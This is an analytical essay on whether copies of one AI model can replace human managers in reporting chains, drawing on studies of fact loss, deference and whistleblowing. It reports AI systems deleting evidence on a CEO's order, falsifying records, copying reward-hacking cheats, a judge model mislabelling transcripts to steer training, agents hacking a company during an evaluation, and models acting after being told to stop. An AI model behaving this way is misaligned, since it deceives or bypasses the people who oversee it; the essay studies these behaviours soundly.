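In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models three jobs that involve reading what others have submitted and writing the final word on it: chairing a parliamentary committee, ruling on a court case, and deciding whether a conference should accept a paper. The models completed more than 12,000 runs on cases from the public records of real institutions. The researchers planted something in the submitted material and looked for its effect on the output.

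Chairing the committee is the closest of the three to writing a board paper. For each of 120 inquiries by UK parliamentary committees, Xie and colleagues took one factual claim from each of two opposing witnesses and rewrote each claim to include two limitations, such as a small sample or a provisional result. The model could open all the written evidence and typically opened every file. The eight models together left out both limitations for 47 percent of the claims they cited. The rate was 20 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 65 percent for GLM-5.3-Flash.

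Suppose the plant reports that a replacement valve passed its test, but that the team tested it only once, in cold weather. If the regional report left out those limits, the board would read only that the valve had passed.

The 47 percent figure is rough. When three people labeled a sample of the reports, the loss rate ranged from 14 to 85 percent depending on the labeler, although their majority verdict matched the automatic one. People evidently disagree about what counts as keeping a limitation, so the rates are more useful for comparing models than as absolute figures. The measure is also lenient, because it counts a claim as intact if one of the two limitations survives. It ignores claims the chairs never cited, which were more than half of the total.

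The judge's job tested whether a model repeats a mistake it could check. In 120 US Supreme Court cases, Xie and colleagues inserted a false procedural fact into one side's arguments, usually about how the lower court had ruled, and left the correct fact in the case record. Only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9 percent) repeated the false version, though some models may have remembered the case instead of checking the record. With a basic prompt, only 9 percent of rulings pointed out the mistake, and Claude Opus 5 was the only model that did so routinely (53 percent). Most of the other rulings gave the right fact without comment or avoided the subject, so a reader would not learn that one side had got it wrong.

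A regional copy with the test log in its context would therefore probably not repeat "tank 14" where the log has "tank 41". But the regional copy at the chemical company has no log, and a check for false statements wouldn't catch the missing instruction not to run the tank.

### A second level that changed almost nothing

In the conference task, one copy of a model acted as area chair. It read a paper, four reviews and the authors' reply, then recommended whether to accept the paper. Another copy, acting as program chair, read the same documents and the recommendation, then made the final decision. For 118 papers, Xie and colleagues set up three vague reviews that argued against the real conference's decision and one specific review that argued for it.

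The final decision went with the vague majority for 20 percent of papers when the model was Claude Opus 5 and for 71 percent when it was GLM-5.3. Even when they saw only the paper, the models disagreed with the conference in 31 percent of cases. This rose to 48 percent when they also saw the reviews and reply. The increase averaged 17 points, but it was 47 points for GLM-5.3 and zero for Opus. Removing the numerical scores from the reviews made little difference, but the models followed larger majorities more often. In a smaller test, decisions followed two vague reviews against one specific review 28 percent of the time, three against one 53 percent, and four against one 62 percent.

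The regional copy reads twelve site reports at once and could give their agreement too much weight. If copies of one model wrote them all, and eleven treat sticking valves as routine, the eleven together may be worth little more than one opinion, but a reader that only counts reports will treat them as eleven independent ones.

The program chair matched the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases, or 99 percent. It may have deferred to the area chair, as a different model might also have done. Or it may have formed its own view from the paper and the reviews, and reached the same conclusion because it was a copy of the same model. Xie and colleagues did not report a run in which the program chair worked without the recommendation or used a different model from the area chair, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right. This matters to an organization because changing the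 model would help only in the second case.

A second prompt listed the duties of each role. For example, it told the program chair to decide independently and to overrule a recommendation that merely counted votes. The program chair still agreed with the area chair 95 percent of the time. Decisions followed the vague majority in 28 percent of cases, down from 48, and committee chairs dropped both limitations from 33 percent of cited claims, down from 47. The drop in following vague majorities may partly reflect a general reluctance to agree, because the prompt also made models less likely to side with a majority whose reviews were specific and matched the real decision (91 percent, down from 99).

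The list of duties also didn't help every model. Opus still dropped both limitations 20 percent of the time, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B about 60 percent. Results also depended on the agent program that ran the model. On 20 hard inquiries, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with its duties listed, kept at least one limitation on 27 percent of the claims it cited in one program and on 69 percent in another. A buyer couldn't rely on general ability either, since GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight models on a capability index but last in the benchmark's overall score with the basic prompt.

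These results are better evidence of how models treat material from lower levels of an organization than of what happens when they share a bias with its author. Xie and colleagues fixed most of that material in advance, so the senior model could not question a witness or reviewer. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the witnesses' limitations and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the reviews, so nearly every senior model was reading another model's text. The benchmark did not compare using the same model at every level with using different models. Models acting as judges favor answers from models that make similar mistakes, so a model might do worse when reading text from a copy of itself, but this is a guess.

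Managers can also send a draft back. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) compared flat teams of agents with teams in which a manager agent reviewed the work and could return it. Both produced reports of the same length, but the managed teams' reports contained 53 percent more hedging words such as "may" and "could". The managed teams' first drafts were no different from the flat teams' reports, so the extra hedging came from the revisions.

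This result doesn't fit a simple account in which each level removes caution. But a hedging word is a poor substitute for a specific limitation. For example, "The valve may have an issue" is more hedged than the technicians' notes, but it leaves out that the valve stuck in two of five tests.

### A shop with a chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a working two-level hierarchy. A Claude agent ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office and lost money, partly because it gave discounts indiscriminately and handed out too many free items. Anthropic then added a second Claude agent as chief executive to manage the shopkeeper. The chief executive set sales targets, received the shopkeeper's reports and decided on requests to treat customers leniently.

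The chief executive refused more than 100 of these requests but approved about eight times as many. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and free items halved in number. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of a sale. The shop became profitable, but it had also moved to newer models and better tools, and Anthropic suspects the improvement may have come despite the chief executive.

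The two agents also missed the same legal problem. An engineer proposed that the shop agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. The shopkeeper saw nothing wrong, and the chief executive called the idea "brilliant". Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions, and the chief executive canceled the plan. Few human managers know that law, so this case is weaker evidence of a shared blind spot than the approvals are.

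Anthropic writes that the chief executive had many of the shopkeeper's blind spots, which made sense "given that they're the same underlying model". This explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic did not test it by giving the chief executive's job to another company's model. Anthropic also suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of the shop's problems. Other companies train their models to be helpful too, so a different model might have been just as generous.

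Some changes worked better. One of the most effective was making the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times with research tools before it answered a customer. This gave it new information, whereas the chief executive mostly gave it a second opinion from the same model. A third agent, which designed and sold merchandise, also did well, and Anthropic credits the clear division between its job and the shopkeeper's.

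In August 2026 Anthropic reported a similar result from groups of agents that spent 12 hours building a computer game. One version of the instructions made a single agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. Other versions prescribed specialized teams or left the agents to organize themselves. The choice of instructions "did not make much difference", and all the games were bad. This also suggests that giving an agent a title adds little by itself, though a software project is only indirect evidence about reporting.

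In another of these experiments, an agent chose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 percent, while the accuracy of weaker Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. The better models could discount the liar because the other scouts disagreed with it.

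### What survives repeated rewriting

Since the 1930s, psychologists have passed stories along chains of people to learn what survives. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) notes that models of such chains predict the content will drift away from the evidence and toward what the learners already expect if each learner sees only the previous one's output. If a language model tends to describe valve problems as routine, each rewrite could make this one sound a little more routine.

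Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran an early version of this experiment on language models, with systems such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. In each chain, 50 copies of one model rewrote a text in turn. Perez and colleagues measured how hostile, positive, difficult and long the text was after each step. They then fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its starting score:

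final score = a + b × starting score

If b is close to zero, every text's score ends near a, whatever its starting score. If b is close to 1 and a is close to zero, texts keep their scores. For values of b in between, passing a text through repeated chains moves its score toward a fixed point, a/(1 − b), just as the severity ratings in the earlier arithmetic all ended up near 10.

Hostility was pulled most strongly toward a fixed level and quickly settled near zero. Looser instructions generally made the pull stronger. For example, positive and negative texts mostly kept their tone when models were told to rephrase without changing the meaning, but changed more when models were told to take inspiration from the text or continue it. Some models made texts shorter, and others made them longer.

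One starting text was a furious message to a former friend who had refused to apologize. After GPT-3.5 rephrased it 50 times, it was a civil note that ended the friendship and kept most of the complaints. Fifty continuations instead turned it into a eulogy for a dear friend. A reporting chain is more like the rephrasing, so an angry technician's report might reach the board with its facts intact but without the anger that could have shown how urgent the problem was.

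A text can also keep losing accuracy through many rewrites without reaching a fixed point. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate news articles into another language and back 100 times. One article was originally about a lorry driver fined after his load of slabs wrecked a passing car. After 100 rounds through Thai, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a large rock hit it and caused an explosion. Articles lost accuracy much more slowly when translated through French.

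Mohamed and colleagues slowed the damage by using a stricter prompt or by reducing the randomness in the model's choice of words. With almost no randomness, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. Calculations that assume identical omissions give a similar result, because a copy of the model that makes the same choices as the one before it has little left to remove.

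### Which details disappear first

A reporting chain has perhaps three to five levels, so the early steps matter more than where the text settles after 50 or 100 steps. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tracked individual facts as copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash passed a text down a chain. They started with a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate three libraries and marked 26 details in it. They told each copy to share the important parts with the next one, and ran the 100-step chain 100 times.

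On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city survived in every chain, and the city council in half of them. Percentages and quotations had half-lives of one to three steps. Hedged statements and the claims that people made in the article had a half-life of one step. A detail with an even chance of surviving each rewrite has a one-in-eight chance of surviving the three between the technicians' notes and the board paper. The plant's name would probably reach the board, but "two tests out of five" might not.

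These figures come from one invented article and one fairly small model. The instruction also invited the copies to be selective, as a request for a summary does. A final copy, writing for a human reader, recovered almost nothing because it had only the last version to work from.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, with the same content but tones ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. Their certainty scores ran from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale. After 100 steps, the tentative versions had become more confident and the certain ones less so, and all ten scored close to 4.4. This is the pattern with a fixed point, in which a dangerous fault and a routine one end up sounding alike. The experiment measured certainty rather than severity, but "do not run this tank" is a very certain sentence. By this pattern, both that warning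 and an overconfident claim that the tank is safe would lose some of their force at each level.

The rewritten texts also expressed less disagreement. A text that set out three views of data privacy kept fewer than one on average, and the share of texts that acknowledged any trade-off fell from 100 to 59 percent. Readers in these experiments found the rewritten texts more credible and polished than the originals but remembered the facts less well. So the more often a model rewrites a report, the less inclined a board member might be to question it.

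### How much the instruction matters

Some of the differences between these experiments come from the instructions the copies received. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of social simulations that use language models, repeated an earlier telephone game with 15 agents. In the original game, each agent had instructions to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the meaning decayed significantly faster. The result was not significantly different from that of a chain whose agents had instructions to be as inaccurate as possible, although the difference was close to significant (p = 0.079).

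The pull toward a fixed point also depends on the model. In experiments by Perez and colleagues, it was weaker with the larger version of Llama 3 than with the smaller one.

The older experiments, which used small models and often loose instructions, may therefore overstate how much a current model would degrade a message that it only has to pass on. In a reporting chain, though, each level also has to shorten what it receives. The company could tell every copy of the model to keep safety instructions word for word. That would probably preserve the warning about the tank if it was in the first report, but not an important fact of a kind that nobody had thought to list.

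### One model or several?

A few experiments have compared chains of one model with chains of several. Perez and colleagues mixed two small models and found that the chain's fixed point often, but not always, lay between the two models' own fixed points. Mohamed and colleagues found that mixing usually made things worse. When models rephrased 30 news articles, Llama alone kept the most facts, followed by Mistral alone, a chain of both, and a chain of three models. We would expect this if different models lose different facts. The results for translation were less consistent. When the translation went through Thai, the mixed chain did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone, and adding a third, slightly larger model slowed the loss of facts.

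The closest test with larger models concerns opinions. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) built chains of three agents that judged whether voters in Taiwan should recall a politician. Every agent read the same official evidence, and the second and third agents also read the previous agent's verdict and reasons. Ten slanted social media comments, shown only to the first agent, moved its verdict by an average of 0.17 on a scale from −1 to +1. Three types of chain used one model throughout, and six used GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in different orders.

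Agents sometimes received a verdict that differed from the one they would have reached from the evidence alone. They adopted it 76 percent of the time when a copy of the same model had written it and 53 percent of the time when a different model had. The messages did not name their author, so something in the verdict or the reasoning must have made the difference. This is the most direct evidence that a model is less critical of a report written by a copy of itself.

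The effect on the outcome was less clear. Among the second and third agents, the comments still shifted verdicts by 0.116 in same-model chains and 0.079 in mixed ones, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.22). With only 32 cases, Hsu and colleagues could not rule out a moderate benefit from mixing models. Every agent also had the full evidence, which kept its verdict closer to its own reading. The regional copy at the chemical company has only the site reports, so it would have no comparable safeguard.

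Nobody seems to have run the comparison that would settle the matter for reporting, with the same notes going up through same-model and mixed chains and a count of which facts reach the top. A test could work like this:

1. Collect a few hundred sets of plant notes, each with plenty of routine news and one fact that independent engineers agree the board must hear.
2. Send each set through four levels, with a shorter length limit at each level.
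3. Use one model throughout in some chains and four different models in others, rotating the four so that each fills every level equally often. Otherwise a mixed chain might do badly only because its weakest model wrote the first report.
4. Send the same notes up a second branch, sometimes with the same models as the first branch and sometimes with others.
5. Have a single copy cut the full notes straight to the length of the board paper, to separate the loss from shortening from the loss from passing the report along.

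If copies of a model share blind spots that other models lack, most of the facts that the same-model chains lose should disappear at the first level. Later levels should lose few, apart from those that the tighter length limits force out. The same-model chains should then deliver more facts than the mixed chains, but a second branch with the same model should rarely recover what the first one lost. If the mixed chains also lose little after the first level, and a second branch with other models recovers few facts, then the different models have much the same blind spots, and buying several would not help much.

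The test would also need chains of human writers. They would be the most expensive part, but without them the test could only compare one model with several, not compare either with the managers they replace.

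## Would any copy report honestly against the rest?

People differ in how readily they report something their colleagues would rather leave out. The one American official who had met Curveball wrote to a superior with doubts about him before Powell's speech, and Frank Raiter told Congress what S&P had put off fixing. If copies of one model don't differ in this way, an organization that uses the model everywhere could end up with only honest reporters or with none.

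### How often people break ranks

*Lies in disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2013) describes an experiment in which each subject rolled a die in private and reported the result. Higher numbers paid more, except that a six paid nothing. Nobody had a reason to report a six falsely, and a fair die lands on six one time in six, so multiplying the share of reported sixes by six estimates the share of people who were honest. That estimate was 39 percent. About 20 percent lied to get the maximum payment, and many others lied but claimed less. Across 90 experiments of this kind, with more than 44,000 people in 47 countries, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

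Exposing an employer can end a career, a much greater loss than the small sum people give up by reporting a die roll honestly. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) studied who had revealed frauds at large US companies. Employees revealed 19 percent of them, industry regulators 16 percent, and the media and auditors 14 percent each. The Securities and Exchange Commission, whose job includes finding such frauds, revealed 6 percent. In the published version, Dyck and colleagues (2010) attribute the pattern partly to differences in access to information and in rewards. Financial rewards helped bring frauds against the government to light without producing more frivolous lawsuits.

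Employees exposed more frauds than any of these other groups did, but other people exposed about four in five, even though some employees must usually have known about the fraud.

### Sixty people and sixty copies

Suppose 60 people handle a company's reports, and each has a 5 percent chance of reporting honestly when the others don't. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports honestly is about 95 percent (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

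If the 60 people were replaced with copies of one model, and the model alone determined what they did, either all of them would report honestly or none would. If 5 percent of the available models are honest and the company picks one at random, its chance of getting even one honest report is 5 percent. The average number of honest reporters is three in both cases, but the human company almost always has a few, while the company using copies usually has none and occasionally has 60.

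The human figure is too high, because colleagues do not decide independently. Suppose that in half of all companies one person in ten would speak up, and in the other half nobody would. The average is still 5 percent, but the chance that somebody speaks up falls to about 50 percent. The rate may also be far below 5 percent. If 60 employees had known about each fraud in the data from Dyck and colleagues, and one of them exposed it 19 percent of the time, each would have had only about a one in 300 chance of speaking up. This estimate is very rough, because a journalist sometimes exposes a fraud before an employee who would have spoken up, and the data leave out frauds that nobody exposed.

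### Do copies vary from run to run?

One objection to the all-or-none argument is that a model's output depends partly on chance. If a model reports honestly in 5 percent of its runs, 60 copies of it will produce at least one honest report about 95 percent of the time, just as 60 independent people with the same rate would. The argument holds only if the rate is almost exactly zero or 100 percent.

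In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) assigned 16 models to monitor staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency firm. In the scenario, an employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to confront the chief executive, and then messages a colleague that he is bleeding in the basement. The chief executive tells the model that he has dealt with the man permanently and asks it to delete the man's messages. Each model received the same prompt ten times.

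Seven of the 16 models deleted the messages in all ten runs, and four never did. The other five varied between runs, with Kimi K2 Thinking deleting them in five. Models raised the alarm less often than they left the messages in place. Twelve never tried to get help for the employee or alert the police. GPT-5.2 did so every time, and three others did so in one, two or three runs.

The models raised the alarm in 10 percent of the 160 runs. Among 60 independent reporters with that rate, the chance that at least one would raise the alarm is 99.8 percent. Among 60 copies of one of these models, picked at random, the chance is only about 25 percent, assuming the 12 models that stayed silent in these runs never raise the alarm.

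But ten runs are too few to establish that. A model that raises the alarm in 5 percent of runs has a 60 percent chance of staying silent in ten runs in a row, yet at least one of 60 copies would probably raise the alarm. Ruling out a 5 percent rate with reasonable confidence would take about 60 silent runs. The test also measured resistance to orders more than willingness to volunteer bad news, since the prompt told the models to obey the chief executive and protect profits.

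*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found more varied behavior. It tested 13 models, 20 times each, in a scenario where a founder who has quietly paid himself $35,000 closes his startup and asks the model to help with the paperwork. Ten of the 13 models falsified company records in some runs but not in others. GPT-5.5 did so in 13 of its 20 runs. In one run it sent investors a misleading figure and removed the payment from the list of assets. In another it refused to send the figure. In a third it sent the notice, found stronger evidence, and then warned investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop.

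Another model played the founder in these runs and could improvise, so the copies of GPT-5.5 did not all have the same conversation. That may be why they varied more than Rivasseau's models, although the tasks and models also differed. This setup is more realistic, since no two copies in a company would read exactly the same documents.

Lynch and colleagues found that models generally helped with the fraud when nothing they wrote showed that they had noticed the harm. This is relevant to the chemical company, where nobody decides to conceal the valve. A copy can't object to an omission it doesn't recognize, but a second copy with slightly different documents might recognize it.

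### How much the instructions matter

In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude 4 might report its users to the authorities if it saw evidence of wrongdoing and its prompt instructed it to "take initiative". The programmer Theo Browne then built SnitchBench to test other models for the same behavior. Willison (2025) recreated the test in *How often do LLMs snitch?* and concluded that the behavior was less specific to Claude than people had assumed.

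Later that year Anthropic released a tool that uses AI agents to test other models in simulated situations. Anthropic's *Petri* lists whistleblowing among the behaviors the tool drew out of 14 models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*, whether a model disclosed misconduct depended heavily on how much autonomy the scenario gave it and whether the organization's leaders were complicit. Some models tried to expose conduct that the scenario explicitly described as harmless.

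Whether an AI blows the whistle depends on the model as well as the prompt. In a surveillance scenario, *Why did my model do that?* (2026) found that Kimi K2.5 blew the whistle at a substantial rate and DeepSeek v3.2 never did.

An organization could therefore make its reports more or less honest by changing a sentence in the instructions. If head office adds "keep it brief and constructive" to a template that every level uses, the sentence reaches every copy at once. A memo to 60 managers would also reach them all, but some of them would ignore it.

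Developers have deliberately limited how far a model may go when it finds wrongdoing. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a model that discovers a massive fraud should generally raise concerns or decline to continue, and should avoid drastic action on its own. Under OpenAI's published rules, as Lynch and colleagues describe them, models should also refuse illicit requests but not act as enforcers of the law. One of Anthropic's reasons is that a model can repeat an error across many conversations. Instead of the single false accusation a mistaken employee would make, a model that misreads a common accounting practice as fraud could accuse managers at all twelve plants.

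A model that follows these rules can still report the valve and explain why it matters. But it normally won't bypass the reporting chain without authorization, so its warning depends on whoever reads the report next.

### When one copy knows something the others don't

Psychologists study a related problem with "hidden profile" tasks. Every member of a group receives some shared facts, which favor the wrong choice. Each member also receives a fact nobody else has, and the right choice becomes clear only when the group combines these private facts.

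Anthropic ran 400 sessions of such tasks per model. In each session, four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. Groups of Claude Mythos 5, the strongest model in the test, chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups of the other models chose correctly only 17 to 36 percent of the time, worse than chance, because the shared facts favored the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the difficulty was in sharing a fact that only one agent had, or in believing that agent.

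Human groups also do badly. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks*, gave people and GPT-4.1 agents the same three evacuation problems. In one, a mudslide blocks the driveway to a hill, so the hill looks like a poor refuge. One member knows that a dam is about to release water toward the bridge on one of the two alternative routes, and another knows that a fire is blocking traffic on the other. After discussion, 20.0 percent of GPT-4.1 agents and 15.6 percent of people chose correctly. When given all the facts from the start, 43.3 percent of single agents and 41.7 percent of people chose correctly before any discussion.

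Discussion raised the agents' score from 1.1 percent, while the people's score fell from 19.8 to 15.6 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Only 96 people took part, in 24 groups, so this is not strong evidence that the model was better. But it doesn't support the idea that human colleagues will listen to the one person who knows about the dam.

Li and colleagues found that cooperative agents tended to seek agreement instead of information. Agents told to be more argumentative raised a wider range of views and were individually more accurate, but their groups had trouble reaching a decision.

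### When a teammate's cheat is accepted

A copy that starts out honest may also change its behavior after seeing what others do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests, one of which contained a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents had instructions not to write code to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

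When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each piece. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Both groups had the same weights and the same rule against cheating.

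The label caused much of the copying, but not all of it. Agents copied a cheat less often when the record labeled it rejected. Yet when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 percent of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat the accepted label as permission and also learn a working method from the cheat itself.

Most of these experiments used one small OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The other OpenAI models in the study and two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 did not, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see one.

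Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early. In one experiment, Vaid put an unlabeled cheat into the record, and 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 when one honest agent had posted a warning in the team's chat, and to 2 when two agents had. In another experiment, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat was unlabeled, but 82 percent did when the record labeled it accepted. A note that an honest agent placed in the record itself, above its own code, made almost no difference.

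A single dissenter can therefore have a large effect on copies of a model, perhaps larger than on people with careers at stake. But Vaid planted these warnings, so the experiments don't show how often a copy would post one unprompted. They also used programming problems with an explicit rule, and companies rarely have a rule about which facts a summary must keep. If the result carries over, an archive of approved reports could work like the shared record. A copy that finds sticking valves listed as "open maintenance items" in last month's board paper, and sees that the board accepted it, has wording to reuse and some reason to think it is allowed.

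Agents also showed little sign of dissent in a real incident. In 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They left messages for one another in filenames, and at least one reasoned that it should carry on because its peers were doing so. William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on how AI systems interact, writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that there is currently no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group.

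He finds this less alarming because an agent would probably have found the messages only if it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents that might have objected may never have known. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for the evaluation and used models with weaker safeguards, and outside investigations were still under way. Vaid also cites a study by Paglieri and colleagues of a group of research agents, some of which did report a cheat to the others but had no tools to stop it from spreading.

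### Getting past the copies above

An honest report from the plant still has to get through the region and head office. Suppose a chain has four levels, and the writer at each independently has a 5 percent chance of passing on an unwelcome fact. The fact then reaches the top about six times in a million. Sixty such people would make up 15 chains, and the chance that any chain delivers the fact is about one in 10,000. There is a 95 percent chance that at least one of the 60 speaks up, but that helps very little unless that person can go around the chain, which is why Downs wanted bypasses.

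Even a report that reaches an organization's leadership may not change its decision. In another scenario from Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 works as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic. It finds an old test result suggesting that a safety claim about a new model is badly overstated. It tells the head of evaluations, then the team leader, then the company's leadership, who reply that they have seen the files and are confident in the result. The company publishes the claim anyway. The model then tries to email outside auditors, finds that it can't, and helps a nervous junior employee write a question about the test for a chat channel that researchers at other companies read.

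Few copies sent confidential information outside the company themselves. In a revised version of this scenario, this happened in nine of 260 runs across 13 models, and no model did it in more than three of its 20 runs. In many of the other runs, copies reported to people inside the company, and these internal reports matter more for a reporting chain.

Copies at higher levels may also share the motive of the copy they are supposed to check. Lynch and colleagues had models judge whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed its instructions in transcripts where it had refused an order on ethical grounds. The right answer was always no. When told that answering no would train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 86 percent of the time, while models from other developers did so 1 to 14 percent of the time. When told that answering no would have the opposite effect,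 Mythos Preview was wrong 17 percent of the time.

The researchers picked refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so the gap between developers may not hold for other subjects. A stricter definition of the labels also cut Mythos Preview's rate to 7 percent, mainly because the model then usually declined to give a label. But the experiment shows how a whole chain could misreport on purpose if every level sympathizes with what the level below has done and so has no reason to expose it.

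A senior copy could also put pressure on a junior one that refuses to cooperate. In *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management*, Brazilek, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) tested whether a manager model coerces a subordinate that refuses a task, and whether it lies about the result. The results differed clearly by developer, and Anthropic's models neither made threats nor falsely reported success.

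The same arithmetic favors a same-model organization if the model is honest. If a model passes on unwelcome facts 95 percent of the time, independently at each level, such a fact would get through four levels 81 percent of the time. If the model always passes them on, every one would get through. With four people who each pass them on 39 percent of the time, the share of fully honest subjects in the die-roll experiment, a fact would get through about 2 percent of the time. An organization of copies as honest as Claude Opus 5.5 was about the faulty test would not need a dissenter, and no company could hire a staff that uniformly honest.

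But that record covers one kind of dishonesty. Vaid notes that Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did in a study by Hu and colleagues. A model that never hides a problem it recognizes could still describe the relief valve as a routine repair at all twelve plants, because that is how it actually ranks the valve.

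## Is one shared bias easier to correct than many different ones?

If one model describes a sticking valve as routine in reports from all twelve plants, its bias is at least predictable. A board that knew about the bias could allow for it in every report, and the company could fix it in one place. Both would be harder with sixty managers who each slant their reports differently. This argument is largely right for errors of tone. It is weaker for omissions, because a reader who knows that facts are missing still has to find out which ones.

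### Discounting a known slant

Counter-biasing, the adjustment that Downs expected superiors to make, works best on a constant bias. If a model takes one point off a severity rating at each of five levels, a board that knows this can add five points and recover the correct rating. The people in the earlier arithmetic took off half a point on average, but the amount varied, so a board that adds back 2.5 points is still left with a typical error of 2.2. The board can therefore correct the model's bias more accurately, even though it is twice as large as the people's average bias.

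A shared bias also takes fewer checked reports to measure. Suppose it takes 40 to estimate one reporter's slant. Sixty managers would require 2,400, while one model would require 40, or 160 if it behaved differently in each of four roles. The company could then change the model's instructions at every level on the same day, although the list of duties that improved some senior models did not improve others.

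Some distortions are harder to undo. If a model moves every rating halfway toward 10 at each of five levels, the board can in principle recover the original rating by multiplying the final distance from 10 by 32. But this would also turn an error of 0.1 in the final figure into an error of 3.2 points, and rounding to whole numbers would erase the differences between faults.

Multiplication can't restore missing items. If a board sees nine problems and knows that the model leaves out 30 percent, it can infer that there are about thirteen, but not what the other four are. A shared bias helps only after someone identifies the kind of fact the model drops. If tests show that it drops instructions to shut equipment down, one extra question in the report template can recover them from all twelve plants. If sixty managers wrote the reports instead, the template would need questions covering what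 each of them tends to leave out.

### Reading silence as bad news

Economists have studied another correction, in which the reader's suspicion makes reporters disclose what they would prefer to hide. Paul Milgrom analyzed the case of a single reporter in 1981. Squintani (2025), in *Strategic Disclosure in Networks*, extended the analysis to chains of reporters who can withhold evidence but cannot forge it.

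Suppose the valve's condition runs from 0 (about to fail) to 100 (as good as new), with every value equally likely. The plant manager can send the test record to the regional manager, who can send it to the board. The board wants to estimate the condition as accurately as possible. Everyone knows that the plant manager wants the estimate to be 20 points too high and the regional manager wants it to be 10 points too high.

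1. Suppose the board assumes a condition of 20 whenever no record arrives. The managers will then withhold any record below 20, because silence gives a higher estimate.
2. The withheld records average 10, so the board should lower its assumption to 10.
3. The managers will now withhold only records below 10, which average 5, so the board should lower its assumption again.
4. This stops only when the board takes silence to mean zero. Neither manager can then gain by withholding a record, so the board sees them all.

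If the regional manager instead wants the estimate to be 10 points too low, perhaps because a bad report brings a bigger maintenance budget, the board's assumption settles at 20 and the board loses part of the information.

| True condition | Board's estimate if both managers lean upward | Who withholds the record if they lean opposite ways | Board's estimate if they lean opposite ways |
|---|---|---|---|
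| 10 | 10 | Plant manager | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | Regional manager | 20 |
| 60 | 60 | Nobody | 60 |

When the true condition is 10, the plant manager wants the board to estimate 30. He withholds the record because the board assumes 20 when it hears nothing, which is closer to 30 than the truth is. When the true condition is 30, the regional manager wants an estimate of 20 and gets it by saying nothing. Together they withhold all records from 0 to 40, which average 20, so the board's assumption is correct on average and nobody has a reason to change. The board can't fix this by being more suspicious. The regional manager gains by withholding if the board takes silence to mean the worst, and the plant manager gains if it takes silence to mean the best. If both biases exceeded 25 points, no record would reach the board.

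Squintani proved that such evidence always gets through if and only if everyone in the chain is biased in the same direction relative to the decision-maker, even if by different amounts. Copies of one model with a shared bias would meet this condition, but a chain of human managers often would not.

Downs's case for officials with opposed interests concerns a different structure. His overlapping offices report through separate branches, so either can reveal what the other hides. In a single chain, either manager can block the record. Squintani finds that when anyone in a group may need to learn from anyone else, the best network is a line in which people connect only to those with the most similar preferences. Information from either side then reaches a decision-maker through people who lean toward that side. The arithmetic on omissions also supported using similar reporters within a branch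 and different ones between branches.

### Claims the board cannot check

Unlike a test record, most of a board paper consists of statements the board can't verify from the page, such as "maintenance is on schedule." Economists call such statements cheap talk. Suppose the plant manager has no record to show and wants the board's estimate to be 10 points too high. The manager will add 10 if the board believes the figure, and 20 if the board subtracts 10, so the board can never rely on an exact figure.

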